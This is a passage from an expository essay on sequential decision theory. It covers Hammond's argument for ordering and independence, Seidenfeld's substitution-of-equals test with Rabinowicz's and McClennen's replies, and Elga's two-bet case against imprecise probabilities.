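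On a third view, which Thoma associates with Machina, an agent judges later choices by the lottery they complete, including risks that have already passed. This supports the equivalence of the two forms but not subtree consistency. An agent's ends do not require both on any of these views, so an agent with the Allais preferences lacks the kind of reason to change them that Hammond's argument needs.

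Thoma sides with McClennen against Seidenfeld, and uses the staged version of the second Allais problem to explain why. The agent prefers the riskier option at the start, but knows that she will take the certain million if she gets to choose later. If someone offers, before the draw, to bind her to the riskier option for a small fee, she will pay it. If she had refused and later chosen the riskier option anyway, she would have been better off by the amount of the fee, whichever ticket won.

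Seidenfeld answers that the agent could not have done this, because she would have taken the million. Thoma replies that the only thing stopping the agent is her practice of following her later preference, which needs a defence. The obvious defence is that getting the lottery she prefers at each moment is one of her ends. But then nobody could criticise an agent who likes certainty so much that she prefers a sure outcome to a lottery with a better outcome in every state. Few critics of expected utility theory would accept that. Katie Steele (2010), in *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice*, also rejects Hammond's argument and replaces it with one based on sure losses.

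Thoma's reply still does not show that the agent must adopt independence, because the agent could avoid the loss by refusing to pay the fee and then choosing either option. The reply also does not restore Hammond's case for ordering. An agent who follows E-admissibility and keeps to her plan can wait for the coin and buy D at the lower price without ever acting against her preferences.

Because Seidenfeld rejects the equivalence, he cannot use Hammond's argument for independence, an axiom he wants to keep. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld defend independence by arguing that an agent who violates it is open to a sequential form of Dutch Book, a set of bets that she finds acceptable but that together lose money whatever happens. To be consistent, Seidenfeld has to find fault with the choices she makes at the nodes themselves, not merely with her failure to follow a better strategy.

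## Seidenfeld's own argument for independence without ordering

In the 1988 paper, Seidenfeld looks for that fault in how the agent's choices change when one option replaces another that she ranks equal to it. Many theorists, including Machina, McClennen and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, had relaxed independence to allow for the choices people make in Allais's problem and in a similar one due to Daniel Ellsberg, in which people prefer betting at known odds to betting at unknown ones. Seidenfeld wrote against this approach, arguing that an agent who relaxes independence and keeps ordering is sequentially incoherent, whereas an agent who follows E-admissibility is not. As the *Editors' Note* makes clear, his defence covers only this one way of giving up ordering.

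An ordinary Dutch Book would not distinguish between the two kinds of rule. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) prove that an agent who follows either Gamma-Maximin or E-admissibility cannot suffer a sure loss from any finite set of bets if her rule would require her to take each one over not betting.

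### Replacing an option with its equal

Seidenfeld's test assumes that the agent reasons backwards from her later choices and counts a plan as feasible only if she would carry it out. It also assumes that her preferences are stable, so she ranks the options at a later node as she ranks them now. The test requires sequential coherence, which means that a plan stays acceptable when an option at one of its choice nodes is replaced by another that the agent ranks as equal.

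The following calculation applies the test to Gamma-Maximin, using Seidenfeld's bets A and B, where the probability p of E is between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent can take 0.4 for certain or have a fair coin tossed. After heads she chooses between A and nothing, and after tails between B and nothing. She would take the bet in either case, since its lowest expected utility is 0.25. The toss therefore gives her A or B with equal probability, which is worth 0.5 whatever p is, so she prefers it to the 0.4.

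Gamma-Maximin ranks a sure 0.25 equal to A. If the 0.25 replaces A, she will still take it over nothing after heads. But the toss is then worth 0.125 + 0.5 × (1 − p), which falls to 0.25 when p is 0.75, so she takes the 0.4 instead. Her first choice has changed, although by her own ranking nothing at the later node has become better or worse.

The same thing happens when all the probabilities are known. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet* ("On Seidenfeld's criticism of sophisticated violations of the independence axiom"), gives an example with the Allais preferences. The agent can go up or down, and wins nothing unless an event with probability 0.11 occurs. If it does, she can choose between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million if she went up, or between that chance and nothing if she went down.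 Going down costs a small fee, say $10.

She knows she would take the million if she went up, so going up amounts to an 11% chance of $1 million. Going down gives her a 10% chance of $5 million, which she prefers even after the fee. If we replace the lower 10/11 chance of $5 million with a sum she ranks equal to it, perhaps $600,000 or $700,000, going down becomes an 11% chance of that sum, and she goes up.

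In the original tree, she is bound at some point to regret going down. If the event fails to occur, she has lost the fee, and if it occurs, both of her options are worse than the two she would have had if she had gone up. McClennen replied that this regret need not last, since she may go on to win $5 million. According to Rabinowicz, Seidenfeld's criticism depends only on the change in her choice after the replacement, not on her regret or on her having passed up a better strategy. Seidenfeld can therefore make it without assuming that she could have chosen that strategy.

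E-admissibility passes the test because it treats fewer options as equal. A has expected utility p, so it is better than a sure 0.25 whenever p is above 0.25, and no other sure amount equals it across the whole range of p. A bet that pays 2 if E occurs and a second fair coin lands heads has the same expected utility as A for every p. Replacing A with that bet leaves the expected utility of every plan unchanged under every probability, so the same plans remain best, provided the agent predicts the same later choices wherever her preferences leave them open.

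This defence requires a strict definition of "equal". E-admissibility permits either option when the agent chooses between A and a sure 0.4, but the rule would fail if that made them equal. If a coin toss gives her A after heads and B after tails, she must prefer the toss to a sure 0.45. If the 0.4 replaces A, she may refuse the toss, because it is worth only 0.325 when p is 0.75. A slight improvement to A would settle the choice between A and the 0.4 if they were equal, but under E-admissibility it does not. Under Gamma-Maximin, raising the sure 0.25 to 0.26 does make the agent prefer it to A.

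### The comments and the rejoinder

Hammond defended both axioms in his comment. His premises rule out E-admissibility even if it passes the substitution test, because it violates his condition on larger and smaller menus.

McClennen, who defended ordering without independence, objected that the test begs the question. Anyone who violates independence already denies that options ranked equal can replace each other at chance nodes. In the Allais case, the agent prefers a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of the sum she ranks equal to a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If she rejects replacement at chance nodes, it is unclear why she should accept it at choice nodes.

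In his rejoinder, Seidenfeld (1988) tried to derive the substitution principle from assumptions his opponents accept: ordering, backward reasoning and stable preferences. Suppose two plans differ only at one later node, where one takes option o and the other takes o′, and the agent ranks o and o′ equal. She first chooses between a branch that leads to both plans and some worse option. At the later node she may take either o or o′. Seidenfeld argued that, by backward reasoning, both plans are acceptable at the start and the worse option is not. Ordering then requires the two plans to rank equal. Because equality is transitive, the result extends to replacements at any number of nodes.

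Seidenfeld rejects ordering, but he can still use it as a premise against opponents who accept it. If the proof is sound, they cannot keep ordering and drop independence while reasoning backwards with stable preferences. The proof does not apply to McClennen's resolute agent, because she does not reason backwards in this way.

### Rabinowicz on tied options

Rabinowicz argues that the proof fails because of how it treats the tie between o and o′. His example uses the Allais lotteries, but the coin toss under Gamma-Maximin shows the same problem with simpler numbers. Suppose the agent first chooses between a sure 0.2 and the coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she can choose A or a sure 0.25, and if it lands tails, she gets B.

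| What the agent expects to take after heads | Lowest expected utility of the toss |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5 |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.375 |
| The sure 0.25 | 0.25 |

If she follows her plan unless she has a reason to depart from it, she can carry out either plan. But she strictly prefers the one that takes A, so only that plan is acceptable and the first step of the proof fails. Rabinowicz notes that Seidenfeld seems unwilling to assume that an agent will stick to a plan in this way.

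Alternatively, she may regard her later choice as random. Then she cannot count on carrying out either plan, so neither is feasible and the first step fails again. At the start, she can decide only to have the coin tossed and see what she does.

Rabinowicz also considers a looser definition, on which a plan is feasible if she might carry it out. Each plan is then worth 0.375, the value of starting it, and both are acceptable. This preserves the first step but undermines ordering, because a plan's value now depends on what else is available. If her alternative were a sure 0.3, she would accept the toss and might take the 0.25 after heads. With A removed, the toss would be worth only 0.25 and she would refuse it, so no single ranking of the plans fits both choices.

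In the first of two replies, *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility*, Seidenfeld (2000) answers that such an agent's preferences are not stable. He considers an agent who ranks a and b equal, but strictly prefers a coin toss between f and b to a coin toss between f and a. Using rules for breaking ties, he shows that if she reasons backwards, she must stop ranking a and b equal at certain choice nodes. In the coin example, an agent who can be relied on to take A after heads seems to prefer A there, although she ranks it equal to 0.25 elsewhere.

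Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, tried to meet this objection by clarifying what stable preferences are. We have good reason to distinguish preferring A from merely taking it to settle a tie. If the sure amount after heads were 0.26, the agent would take it and abandon her plan. So at that node she still ranks A equal to 0.25, and her plan only breaks the tie.

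*The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts* (Seidenfeld 2000) explains how present and future preferences are connected. A called-off act takes effect only if some event occurs, such as "A if the coin lands heads, and otherwise B". Independence links the agent's preferences between such acts to her preferences between A and 0.25 outright. If she does not care about the coin itself, she has the same preference between A and 0.25 on the supposition that it lands heads as she has outright. If her preferences are stable, she will still have that preference once the coin has landed heads. Seidenfeld constructs two called-off acts that are both acceptable in the same sequential decision, although the agent strictly prefers one to the other. He calls this an inconsistency.

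Rabinowicz's objection concerns the proof in the rejoinder, and the change of choice that Seidenfeld found does not depend on ties. If 0.26 replaces A in the original tree, the agent again refuses the toss, although she ranks 0.26 above A. This does not answer McClennen's question, since someone who rejects independence may accept that improving one part of a plan can make the whole worse. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice*, Steele finds Seidenfeld's argument much more persuasive than others have found it. She thinks it depends on how one models future choices between tied branches, and considers how an opponent might resist it.

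### Whether Seidenfeld can refuse Hammond's argument and keep his own

Hammond and Seidenfeld both argue from choices in trees to axioms on preference, but they start from different assumptions. If we overlook that difference, Seidenfeld may seem to accept sequential reasoning only when it supports the axiom he likes.

| | Hammond | Seidenfeld |
|---|---|---|
| Trees covered | Every finite tree | The trees needed for the test and the proof |
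| Later choices | The same as if the rest of the tree were the whole problem | The same, given stable preferences |
| Plans compared at the start | All strategies | Only plans the agent would carry out |
| Replacement of equals | Follows from the theorem | Assumed in the paper, derived in the rejoinder |
| Ordering | Derived | Taken from the opponent |
| Conclusion | Ordering and independence | Independence, for anyone who keeps ordering |

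The test in the 1988 paper is consistent with Seidenfeld's refusal to equate a tree with a list of strategies. In both versions of the coin example, the agent compares the 0.4 only with a plan she would carry out. Hammond's argument also requires her to compare plans she would abandon.

Seidenfeld's proof in the rejoinder is harder to reconcile with that refusal. He infers that the agent ranks two plans equally because she may end up carrying out either one in a tree. Hammond makes a similar inference from tree to list, which Seidenfeld rejects when defending E-admissibility. A follower of Gamma-Maximin can answer Seidenfeld in the same way. She may take either A or 0.25 after heads, but this does not show how she would rank the two plans if she could choose one at the start.

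The inconsistency in Seidenfeld's last reply raises the same difficulty. If a decision rule is at fault when it makes two acts acceptable in the same sequential decision even though the agent strictly prefers one of them, then E-admissibility is at fault too.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Adam Elga (2010) uses a case of this kind to argue that rational agents must have precise probabilities. Someone offers an agent a bet against H, the proposition that it will rain tomorrow, and immediately afterwards a bet on H. She cares only about money, knows that both offers are coming, and will not change her opinion about H in between. Her probability p for H is imprecise, ranging from 0.1 to 0.8.

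| | If H | If not H | Expected gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet against H | −$10 | $15 | 15 − 25p | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Bet on H | $15 | −$10 | 25p − 10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | 5 | $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 | 0 | $0 |

The bet against H is favourable if p is below 0.6, and the bet on H is favourable if p is above 0.4. Her range includes values on both sides of each threshold, so E-admissibility lets her refuse either bet, as long as she expects to treat the second offer the same way whatever she does about the first. She may therefore refuse both and get nothing, although accepting both would have gained her $5 for certain. An agent with a single probability would never refuse both, because no value of p makes both bets unfavourable. If the agent with the range chose from the four rows of the table at the start, E-admissibility would rule out refusing both.

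E-admissibility can even permit a sure loss. Suppose the agent takes the other side of each bet, so that she wins $10 on the first if H is true and loses $15 otherwise, and wins $10 on the second if H is false and loses $15 otherwise. E-admissibility permits her to accept the first because p could be above 0.6, and the second because p could be below 0.4. Together they lose $5 whether or not H is true. The theorem about sure loss does not exclude this, since it covers only bets the agent must accept.

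Seidenfeld could reply that allowing a bad result differs from forcing one. In the coin example, Gamma-Maximin forces the agent to change her choice, whereas E-admissibility always leaves her free to accept both of Elga's bets. This distinction supports his original test, but not his last reply to Rabinowicz, in which he counts it as an inconsistency that two acts are merely acceptable together.

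Seidenfeld had accepted this kind of caution long before Elga wrote. In a 1984 footnote that Elga quotes, Seidenfeld recalls hearing that General George C. Marshall defined a coward as someone who would refuse both a bet on an event and a bet against it at odds of 1:2, and comments, "I am sure that cowards may be rational." Elga also reports that Seidenfeld anticipated the problem in his papers of 1990 and 1994, where he treated the sequential and one-shot versions as different decisions. Levi goes further, saying that an agent has no obligation to choose by the same probability function on both occasions. Elga thinks refusing both bets is plainly irrational, but admits he has no further argument for this.

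After corresponding with Seidenfeld, Elga added that the result depends on the agent's "security rule". In Levi's theory, an agent can use such a rule to choose among the options that E-admissibility permits, for example by picking the one with the highest minimum expected gain. If she has refused the bet against H, she will refuse the bet on H too under this rule, since its lowest expected gain is −$7.50. If she has accepted the bet against H, she will add the bet on H, because holding both guarantees her $5, while the lowest expected gain from holding only the first is −$5. Foreseeing this, she accepts the first bet, since accepting leads to $5 and refusing leads to nothing. If she applied the rule to each bet separately, ignoring what she already held, she would refuse both.

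This solution brings back violations of independence, because the security rule chooses among E-admissible options as Gamma-Maximin does. It picks a sure 0.4 over A, but reverses that choice when a coin toss mixes each with B. Seidenfeld can still say that independence holds for admissibility, but it no longer holds for the agent's final choices.

A rule that an agent must stick to a plan or avoid bad sequences of choices would help Seidenfeld less. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money and is offered a bet on H. In one situation she has just refused a bet against H, and in another she was never offered it. Her beliefs and the money at stake are the same in both, so Elga concludes that rationality must require the same of her. Seidenfeld's own objection to Hammond depends on subtree consistency, which has the same implication. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities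 be sharp?*, nonetheless argue that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

### Hammond's theorem in the 2026 forum debate

Grilo (2026) returned to Elga's case in July in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, sharing a summary of the paper on an online forum and endorsing its conclusion. One reader, Evan LaForge, replied that an agent who knows both bets are coming has four options and can rule out taking neither bet. Another, Michael St Jules, proposed that she accept the bet against H, because that makes it impossible to end up with neither. E-admissibility alone does not require this, because refusing the bet against H is better if p is 0.8 and she expects to bet on H in any case.

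A commenter called simon, working with the language model Claude Fable, used Hammond's theorem against LaForge's approach. Treating the two offers as one choice among four strategies assumes the equivalence of normal and extensive form. This assumption, together with Hammond's other premises, leads to complete preferences and, simon concludes, precise probabilities. To keep imprecise probabilities, LaForge would have to reject subtree consistency, and Sally's case is an argument for it.

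That is a fair objection to LaForge, but it does not affect Seidenfeld, who rejects the equivalence. The comment also describes giving up ordering as an alternative to giving up one of the principles about trees. Hammond's premises imply ordering, so Seidenfeld has to give up both. Because he rejects the equivalence, he cannot rule out refusing both bets merely by pointing out that E-admissibility excludes that option from the list.
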